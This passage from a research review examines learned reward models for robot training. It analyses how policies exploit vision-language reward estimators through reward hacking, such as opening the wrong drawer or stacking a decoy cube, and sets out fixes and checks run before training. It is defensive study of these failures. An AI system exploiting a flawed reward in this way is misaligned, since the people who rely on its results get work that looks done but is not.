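Suppose an accurate estimator gives one value per second. In a ten-second success, its values rise from 0.1 to 1.0 and add up to 5.5. In a 30-second failure, they rise to 0.4 by the fourth second and stay there, so they add up to 11.4, a higher total than the success gets even though every estimate is correct.

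Sampling the same number of frames from each video removes the effect of length but favours early progress. With ten frames each, the success still totals 5.5, while a failure that reaches 0.3 in its first frame and then stays at 0.6 totals 5.7. Comparing final estimates would rank both pairs correctly.

Summing the estimates matches one way of using these models. Schroeder and colleagues reward a policy with its estimated progress at every step, so training favours a high total. *Robometer*'s method for training a robot while it practises instead subtracts 1 from the estimate at each step. In the example with different lengths, the totals then become −4.5 for the success and −18.6 for the failure, which is the right order. The published agreement rates therefore depend on both the estimator and the way its output is turned into a reward. They may understate how well the estimators recognise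 a finished task, by an amount that depends on the lengths of the rollouts and how each estimator samples them.

### Showing the estimator what failure looks like

Tian and colleagues argue that estimators give scores that are too high because their training data contains so few failures. To test this, they added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions made little difference, but videos of real failures improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. For pouring and tool use, videos were not enough, but adding a score for every frame of the failed attempt improved agreement by about 10%.

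Nobody had labelled those frames, so the researchers generated the scores with GVL. They asked it to score a pair of rollouts ten times, kept an answer that agreed with the human preference, and used the scores for the worse rollout as the example. The pairs came from the evaluation tasks. The test excluded the rollout that supplied Robo-Dopamine's goal image, but the researchers don't say whether it also excluded these pairs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from human preferences leaking into the prompt.

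Schroeder and colleagues provide separate evidence that training on failed attempts matters. When they left real failures out of their estimator's training data but kept demonstrations with reversed segments, policies more often learned to earn high predicted progress without completing the task, which is called reward hacking. Reversed video teaches an estimator that progress can fall, but it contains no examples of a gripper hovering beside an object it never picks up.

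### What happens when a policy trains on the score

The tests on stored videos measure how an estimator judges attempts that already exist, but training on its scores changes which attempts occur.

Schroeder and colleagues trained policies on 40 tasks, starting from random actions and using predicted progress as the only reward. With GPT-5 or Gemini models as the estimator, many of the failed tasks ended with high predicted progress and low true success. In a manual review of 100 rollouts across all the estimators, the researchers attributed 42% of GPT-5's failures and 38% of Gemini 3 Pro's to predicting success that the images contradicted. For example, a model might classify an object hidden behind the gripper as lifted. The share for SOLE-R1 was 9%. Its failures came more often from missed brief events or unclear views, which left the reward signal too weak for the policy to learn from.

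In Hu and colleagues' test, SOLE-R1's progress estimate still rises 64% of the time when the robot handles the wrong object. A policy that starts from random actions may rarely complete a smooth movement with the wrong object, so resistance to hacking in one training set-up need not carry over to another.

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which a policy's success rate and wrong-object failures both rise. This is less obvious than a policy that achieves almost nothing, which anyone measuring its success rate will notice.

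The main task is to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet to at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open, and an attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot opens it more than 20 mm further without opening the middle drawer to 54 mm. The robot starts with a diffusion policy, which generates short sequences of actions by gradually removing noise. This policy succeeds in 17.2% of attempts and opens the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

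Each training run uses 5,040 practice attempts. In the main runs, the reward is Robometer's predicted probability of success at the last of eight frames. In the control runs, the reward is the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer has opened. The table shows changes in percentage points, measured over 512 test attempts per policy and averaged over five runs each for Robometer and the simulator's measurement, and three for the others.

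| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward, 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95% intervals extend about 3 to 5 points either way, so the +1.6 is compatible with no change. Every Robometer run increased both outcomes. Because the control used the same starting policy and training method, the learned reward probably caused the extra wrong-object failures.

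### Why the reward model looked accurate

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer barely separated successes from wrong-object failures, with a ROC-AUC of 0.539, where 0.5 is chance. A check before training that pooled all failures would still have been reassuring, because the ROC-AUC was 0.850.

The overall figure is high because most failures were easy to recognise. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 were other failures, in which the robot usually made little progress. The ROC-AUC for successes against those other failures was 0.914. Weighting the two comparisons by the number of failures gives the total:

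(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Robometer evidently distinguishes opening a drawer from other tasks but makes little use of which drawer the instruction names. Luo and colleagues rescored a larger set of attempts as if the instruction had been to open the top drawer. Attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. With the instruction "pick up the cup", both averages fell below 0.02.

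### Which outcomes training makes more common

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises large changes to the policy. The aim is to maximise

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy, π is the trained one, and r is the reward for an attempt. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of attempts has moved from the original. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β allows stronger optimisation.

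Suppose each outcome i has a fixed reward rᵢ and a starting share qᵢ. The task is to choose new shares pᵢ that add up to 1 and maximise Σpᵢrᵢ − βΣpᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). At the maximum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another brings no gain, so rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) has the same value for every outcome. Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = qᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ qⱼ exp(rⱼ/β)

The best policy therefore multiplies each outcome's starting share by exp(rᵢ/β), where rᵢ is the outcome's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. As 1/β increases, ln pᵢ changes at the rate rᵢ − r̄, where r̄ is the current average reward. An outcome becomes more common whenever its reward exceeds that average, even if success earns more.

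On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies an average of about 0.18 for other failures. The table applies the formula as if every attempt earned the average score for its outcome.

| Penalty β | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.8% | 0.32 |
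| 0.5 | 29.7% | 22.9% | 47.4% | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 2.4% | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 0.64 |

With β at 0.5, successes rise by 12.5 points and wrong-object failures rise by 8.8, which is roughly the pattern in the real runs. The added successes and wrong-object failures replace attempts in which the robot achieved little. Wrong-object failures start to decline only after the average reward passes 0.61, when other failures have almost disappeared. With a true reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, they would decline from the start.

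Real scores vary within each outcome, so Luo and colleagues also applied the formula to each of the 512 starting attempts. It gave increases of 9.7 points for success and 7.2 for wrong-object failures, compared with 10.0 and 10.2 in all eight Robometer runs, including three repetitions. They chose β to match the reward gain from training, so the size of these changes is not an independent prediction. The formula also only reweights existing behaviour, so it leaves out any new behaviour that training can create.

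Strong optimisation can produce a worse result than the last row suggests if wrong-object failures receive the very highest scores. In a more restricted set-up, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns for an unchanged policy. One run of this kind with Robometer's reward increased wrong-object failures from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and reduced successes from 12 to 4. The falling success rate would expose the problem in that run, but in the main drawer runs the success rate kept rising.

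### A prediction made before training

The drawer explanation came after the first results, so a second task provides a stronger test. The robot must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy tends to choose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaces stacking the target. The relevant comparison is therefore between the scores for stacking the decoy and stacking the target, rather than between the decoy and all attempts.

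With the target in the first position and a nearly identical red decoy in the second, Robometer scored decoy stacks 0.67 on average and correct stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that decoy stacks would become more common, and their share rose from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and correct ones 0.73. The researchers predicted no increase in decoy stacks, and the share fell from 18% to zero. They also correctly predicted no increase for a third arrangement, which mixed red and blue decoys.

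These results are good evidence for the explanation because only the position of the cubes changed between the first two tests. They also show that applying the rule takes some judgement, because an evaluator first has to know which outcomes replace one another. In the swapped arrangement, decoy stacks scored 0.52 against an average of 0.34 for all attempts, so the comparison that works for the drawer would have given a false alarm.

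### The wrong drawer on a physical robot

Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained drawer policies on a Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials per condition. The policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on true completion and 8.3% for the starting policy. The difference between the two trained groups was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The success rate rose from 10.8% for the starting policy to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true completion.

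Robometer made the same mistake on video from the real robot. It gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials.

### From a success score to a progress score

Most of this evidence concerns a predicted probability of success, and the main runs ignore Robometer's separate progress output. The runs on the published recipe are more relevant to progress estimators because their reward at each step is the progress estimate minus 1, until the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. Wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 points under this reward too.

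The recipe still combines progress estimates with a success test. In attempts from the restricted set-up, the test fired on 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes. It also fired earlier on the failures, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes, so the failures incurred fewer penalties. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the increase came from the progress estimates.

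Luo and colleagues do not test VOC, so the connection to ordering scores is an inference based on Hu and colleagues' finding that Robometer has a VOC of 0.98 but still gives rising estimates for the wrong object. If opening the wrong drawer earns an above-average total reward, the formula predicts more wrong-drawer openings, however well the estimator orders successful videos. But a high VOC doesn't make an estimator easier to exploit, since ARS has the highest VOC in Hu and colleagues' test and gives the least credit to wrong objects.

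A low rate of false credit on existing recordings is not enough protection either. Robometer gave false credit to only 9% of the relevant failed rollouts in RRM-Bench-1K, but training can make such failures common.

### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Luo and colleagues propose a fix that removes the score a failed attempt gains by moving the wrong object, without anyone having to label the outcome. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the eight frames again, and gives them to Robometer. For example, if the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its starting position.

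On the starting policy's drawer attempts, this lowered the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new score raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the wrong-object failure rate by 1.9 points, almost the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had produced 69% decoy stacks, all three runs ended with no decoy stacks. On the physical robot, the repaired drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

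In one control, rendering the frames again without moving anything back still produced many wrong-object failures, so the benefit comes from the reset. A second control gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. This was much too strict, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer. Training on that rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

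The repair requires a simulator and a reliable list of the objects named in the instruction. It also hides side effects: if the robot opens the correct drawer but knocks over an unnamed cup, the program puts the cup upright before Robometer evaluates the result. The repair does not help when the robot handles the correct object badly, such as when it spills nuts from the correct cup.

### Checking a reward before using it

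Luo and colleagues also suggest a test that works without the repair. An evaluator runs the starting policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compares the average rewards of the competing outcomes. On a physical robot, a person can label videos of the attempts. Their checks used 120 to 512 attempts, whereas one training run used 5,040. The prediction was correct in all nine main studies, although they made two of the nine predictions after training. The test covers only the kinds of failure that the evaluator thought to label, and a policy may learn a new kind during training.

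*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, points out that evidence that a reward model resists reward hacking usually comes from its own developers. It proposes rescoring the trained policy's rollouts with a panel of verifiers that were not used in training. This would expose a weakness specific to one model, but the verifiers on a panel can also share a weakness. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to the top drawer, RoboReward gave 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one. A panel of Robometer and RoboReward could therefore give high scores to a policy that opens the wrong drawer, so at least one check should come from simulator measurements or a person watching the robot.

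## Does a higher ordering score predict a better trained policy?

Ma and colleagues introduced VOC partly because training policies to test an estimator takes many resources, and they write that VOC has "strong predictive power" for policy learning. If so, researchers could choose an estimator by its VOC and skip most of the robot trials. Five papers report both ordering scores and policy results, but most include policies trained with only one or two learned estimators. Policy results also depend on how researchers turn an estimator's predictions into a training signal.

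### Turning predictions into a training signal

The simplest method rewards the robot with its predicted progress at every step, so rₜ = vₜ. A robot that gets stuck holding a bowl just above the rack, at a predicted progress of 0.8, would receive a total reward of 72 over 90 steps, while a robot that finishes the task ends the attempt and stops receiving rewards. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by subtracting 1 from each estimate, so the stuck robot receives −0.2 per step.

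Another method rewards the change in progress, vₜ₊₁ − vₜ, so the stalled robot gets no further reward. The rewards over an attempt add up to the last estimate minus the first. If the first estimate is 0, a robot that finishes the task gets 1 in total, and one that stalls at 0.8 gets 0.8.

However, reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. Tan and colleagues show that discounting brings back the incentive to stall. The discounted total is

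Σγᵗ(vₜ₊₁ − vₜ) = −v₀ + (1 − γ)Σγᵗvₜ₊₁

The last term is a discounted sum of progress itself, so a policy does well by reaching high progress quickly and staying there. With γ = 0.99, a robot whose progress rises evenly to 0.8 in ten steps and then stalls forever gets 0.76, while one that finishes the task by rising evenly to 1 over 100 steps gets only 0.63.

Tan and colleagues' solution is to discount the later estimate inside the reward and add a separate reward for completion:

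rₜ = cₜ + γvₜ₊₁ − vₜ

Here cₜ is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Over an endless attempt, the discounted progress terms cancel and leave only −v₀, which the robot's actions cannot affect. Each step stalled at a progress estimate of 0.8 now earns a reward of −0.008. In theory, the progress estimates can speed up or slow down learning but cannot change which policy is best.

This guarantee holds only if the completion reward is correct. Tan and colleagues take that reward from the same estimator, counting any estimate of at least 0.95 as completion. If the estimator gives 0.97 to a robot that racks a plate instead of the bowl, the robot still receives the full reward.

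### Weighting demonstrated actions

Progress estimates can also guide imitation. Ma and colleagues, for example, weight each demonstrated action by exp(τΔv), where Δv is the action's predicted gain in progress.

Suppose a demonstration has four actions. One predictor outputs 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, and another outputs 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 1. Both have a VOC of 1. The table shows their weights with τ = 5.

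| Action | Even predictor's weight | Share of total | Late predictor's weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for the bowl | 3.5 | 25% | 1.3 | 2% |
| Grasp it | 3.5 | 25% | 1.3 | 2% |
| Carry it to the rack | 3.5 | 25% | 1.3 | 2% |
| Release it | 3.5 | 25% | 70.1 | 95% |

The even predictor's weights are all equal, so training is the same as plain imitation apart from a constant factor. The late predictor puts almost all the weight on releasing the bowl, so the policy gets little training in picking it up. Dividing the late predictor's outputs by 100 would make its weights nearly equal too, but would not change its VOC.

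Chen and colleagues limit these differences in TOPReward by weighting each action by exp(0.2Δr), capped at 2, where Δr is the change between samples in the log-probability that the task is complete. An action reaches the cap only if that probability rises about 32-fold. An action with no predicted gain has a weight of 1, so a single jump can't dominate training.

### Seven real tasks with two arms

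Ma and colleagues' evidence for the link comes from seven real tasks on a two-armed robot. For each task, they trained one diffusion policy by plain imitation and another with weights from GVL, which had one solved example in its prompt. They tested each policy ten times. The fractions in the table presumably reflect partial credit.

| Task | VOC | Plain imitation | With GVL weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
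| Hand over a banana | 0.73 | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| Fold a dress | 0.66 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Close a laptop | 0.59 | 6.5 | 9 | +2.5 |
| Put a bowl in a rack | 0.57 | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Hand over a pen | 0.43 | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Remove gears | 0.19 | 7 | 4.67 | −2.33 |
| Open a drawer | 0.09 | 6 | 4 | −2 |

Across seven tasks, the rank correlation between VOC and improvement is 0.64. Ma and colleagues see a clear correlation, but with so few tasks, one at least this strong in either direction would occur about 14% of the time if VOC and improvement were unrelated.

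The correlation also depends heavily on the gears and drawer tasks, falling to 0.10 across the other five. Folding a dress has the second-highest VOC but shows no improvement, while handing over a pen has a much lower VOC and gains 1.5 successes.

Ma and colleagues attribute both losses to the overhead camera's lack of resolution. The poor view therefore caused both the low VOC and the poor learning, because it made the estimates noisy, which led training to emphasise the wrong actions. The low VOC was a useful warning here, but this doesn't show that raising VOC from 0.6 to 0.9 would improve a policy.

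The results are also noisy because each policy had only ten trials. When a policy succeeds about 60% of the time, the difference between two sets of ten trials has a standard error of about 2.2 successes, nearly as large as the biggest changes in the table. Over all seven tasks, the weighted policies scored 57% and the plain ones 54%.

This experiment compares tasks rather than estimators. Folding a dress and opening a drawer differ in length, difficulty and demonstration quality, all of which could affect how much weighting helps. A researcher choosing between two estimators for one task needs a comparison of estimators on that task.

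### Policy gains from a single estimator

Chen and colleagues tested weighted imitation on six real tasks with a small single-armed robot. They started from a policy pretrained on 200 hours of data and collected 50 demonstrations per task. With TOPReward weights, the average score over ten trials, counting partial success, rose from 4.8 to 6.8. Scores rose on every task, including from 7 to 10 for placing a doll in a box.

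This is good evidence that TOPReward's weights help, but weak evidence that a higher VOC predicts a better policy. Chen and colleagues trained policies with only one progress estimator, so they could not test whether policies improve with VOC or whether another high-VOC estimator would fail to help. A clock predictor has a VOC of 1, but its weights would produce plain imitation. Any benefit from the weights must therefore come from the unevenness of TOPReward's predictions, and VOC does not measure that unevenness. A control that weighted actions only by their position in the demonstration would show how much of the gain depends on the images.

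Tan and colleagues also trained policies with a single progress model, but varied how they turned its estimates into rewards. On three real tasks, their full method averaged 85.0% success. Removing the correction for discounting lowered the average to 41.3%, and they report that the policy stopped at good-enough states instead of finishing.

Both cases used the same progress model, so its VOC on any fixed set of videos was the same. An estimator with excellent ordering scores can therefore still produce a poorly trained policy if the reward formula is wrong, and a better estimator might not fix this.

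Compared with a reward given only for completion, a progress reward helped less in simulation than on real robots. Over ten simulated tasks, final success was 81.0% with the progress reward and 79.9% without it. But training reached 80% of its final success rate after 395 attempts with the progress reward, instead of 560. This fits the theory that progress estimates mainly affect the speed of learning. On eight real tasks, final success was 95.2% with the progress reward and 68.0% without it, but the two methods used different learning algorithms, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

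### Comparing several estimators

*Robometer* comes closest to a controlled test. The researchers trained three versions of their model on data from the LIBERO robot simulator. One learned only to predict progress, another also learned to pick the better of two attempts, and the full version added failed attempts to those comparisons. The table shows their scores on unfamiliar tasks. Kendall's correlation here measures how well a version ranks failed and successful attempts, and the last column is the average difference between the final estimates for the two groups.

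| Version | VOC (Pearson) | Kendall, whole attempts | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| With comparisons | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| With comparisons and failures | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

The researchers then trained policies from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave, with five runs for each reward. They chose these tasks because policies rewarded only for success eventually succeed nearly 100% of the time, so the comparison measures how quickly each policy learns. Policies trained with the full version learned faster than those trained with the other two, and two to four times as fast as those trained with the success-only reward.

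This result is compatible with VOC being useful, but the full version leads on every measure. Its VOC is only slightly higher than the progress-only version's (0.98 against 0.96), while its gap between successes and failures is about four times as large. The progress-only version and the version with comparisons would make a more informative pair, because the first has the higher VOC and the second has the higher Kendall's correlation. But even this pair would not isolate the effect of ordering, since both measures change together.

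The researchers compared Robometer with the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model on a real robot. Robometer's VOC on unfamiliar robots and scenes was 0.94, and RoboReward's was 0.88. Training with each model started from a policy that succeeded in 20% of attempts at moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table. After about 45 minutes of practice, success reached 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. On a longer task, putting corn in a pot and then adding the lid, success reached 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

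RoboReward is therefore a high-VOC estimator that failed to improve a policy. According to *Robometer*, RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The models also differ in their training data, output scales and methods of detecting success, so the 0.06 difference in VOC explains little by itself.

### A reward trained on the policy's own attempts

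Wu and colleagues' model, eVTA₀, predicts the probability that an attempt will eventually succeed. It learns from 890 successful and 710 failed attempts by a policy instead of from demonstrations. The training target for the last frame is the outcome, with partial credit for failures that resemble successes. For each earlier frame, the target is a prediction from a slowly updated copy of the model that also receives the next frame. Information about the outcome therefore spreads from the last frame to earlier ones.

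A perfectly accurate estimate of success probability need not rise over time. Averaged over what could happen next, its value one step later equals its value now. If a policy succeeds 99% of the time, an accurate estimate starts near 0.99 and has almost no room to rise, so slight noise could give it a low VOC. Ordering is therefore a less natural test for success probabilities than for progress percentages.

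In the policy experiments, the policy trained with each reward got the same 6,400 practice attempts. eVTA₀ gave the highest average success rate on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, with gains of 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points over the starting policy. On LIBERO-Long, the group with the longest tasks, the success rate rose by 10.8 points with eVTA₀ and fell by 13.8 with Robometer. The rate fell by 1.4 points with a reward for success alone and rose by 2.2 with a hand-written reward.

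Wu and colleagues evaluated the original Robometer and a version fine-tuned on LIBERO, but they do not say which one they used to train the policy. The table gives the scores of both versions on LIBERO-Long.

| Estimator | VOC | VROC | Kendall, whole attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, original | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.16 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| eVTA₀ | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.93 |

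If the fine-tuned version trained the policy, an estimator with near-perfect VOC made the policy worse, and VROC and Kendall's correlation would also have given little warning. If the original version trained it, its near-zero VOC would have correctly predicted the poor result.

The original version's scores are surprising, because *Robometer* reports a VOC of 0.96 on another part of LIBERO, which also supplied some of its training data. Using Pearson's correlation is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the two set-ups probably differ in some other way. Wu and colleagues' comparison also included only one training run per reward. These results support eVTA₀ as a reward, but they can't show whether VOC predicts policy success.

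### Filtering, weighting and reinforcement learning

How useful an ordering score is probably depends on what the estimator is used for. Filtering existing attempts mainly requires ranking whole attempts, so an error in the estimator's output halfway through a video does little harm if failed attempts still rank below successful ones.

Ma and colleagues' VOC filter misclassified at least a quarter of the simulated attempts, but policies trained only on attempts that passed the filter still did better than policies trained on all of them at every threshold from 0 to 0.75. The benefit shrank slightly at 0.75 because too few attempts remained. A fairly weak detector can therefore be useful, since a policy can still work when its training data includes some failures.

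*Robometer* similarly searched unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot for segments that matched an instruction, ranking them either by direct comparison or by their VOC. On the tasks of stirring a pot and opening a red drawer, policies trained on the selected segments succeeded 4.5 times as often, on average, as those trained with the best alternative method. The alternatives also found relevant segments, but more of theirs showed failed or clumsy attempts.

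The estimator with the higher average VOC on successes can still be the worse one for filtering. On RoboFAC, a VLM fine-tuned directly on the dataset had a VOC of 0.73, compared with 0.65 for Robometer without fine-tuning. But the VLM's Kendall correlation for ranking whole attempts was only 0.10, compared with 0.44 for Robometer, so Robometer is the better choice for discarding failures.

VOC should be most informative for weighted imitation because both use successful demonstrations. A very low score suggests noisy predictions, as it did for the drawer and gears. Even when the ordering is good, the weights depend on how much each action raises the estimate, so a researcher has to check those changes separately.

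Reinforcement learning is harder for an estimator because the policy produces new attempts and repeats the ones that earn high rewards. A failure that the estimator scores too highly can be rare in a test set but become common during training, as the wrong-drawer failures did in *CRITICHACK*. The estimator therefore has to be accurate on behaviour that did not exist when researchers tested it.

Wu and colleagues tried to address this by updating eVTA₀ as the policy changed. On two real tasks, they collected 50 attempts, trained the reward model and the policy, then repeated the process with 50 attempts from the improved policy. The final policies succeeded in 85 of 100 trials, compared with 75 of 100 when they trained the reward model once on all the collected attempts. The difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the idea that a reward model needs to be updated as the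 policy changes.

### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these five papers correlates VOC with policy success across many estimators. Such a study would need to use the same tasks, starting policy, reward formula and amount of practice for every estimator, with several training runs for each. It should also measure how well each estimator separates successes from failures, because better models tend to improve on both this and VOC.

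The rank correlation needed for significance at the 5% level falls from about 0.65 with ten estimators to about 0.45 with 20.

A smaller test could use two models that Wu and colleagues have already trained, eVTA₀ and a version that used the final outcome as the target for every frame. The two separate successes from failures almost equally well, with Kendall correlations of 0.98 and 0.93, but their average VOC scores are 0.84 and 0.37. Their VROC scores are 0.77 and 0.37, so they differ in their response to reversed video as well as in forward ordering. Wu and colleagues did not train a policy with the low-VOC version. Doing so would show whether better temporal ordering helps a policy when the ability to recognise success stays nearly the same.
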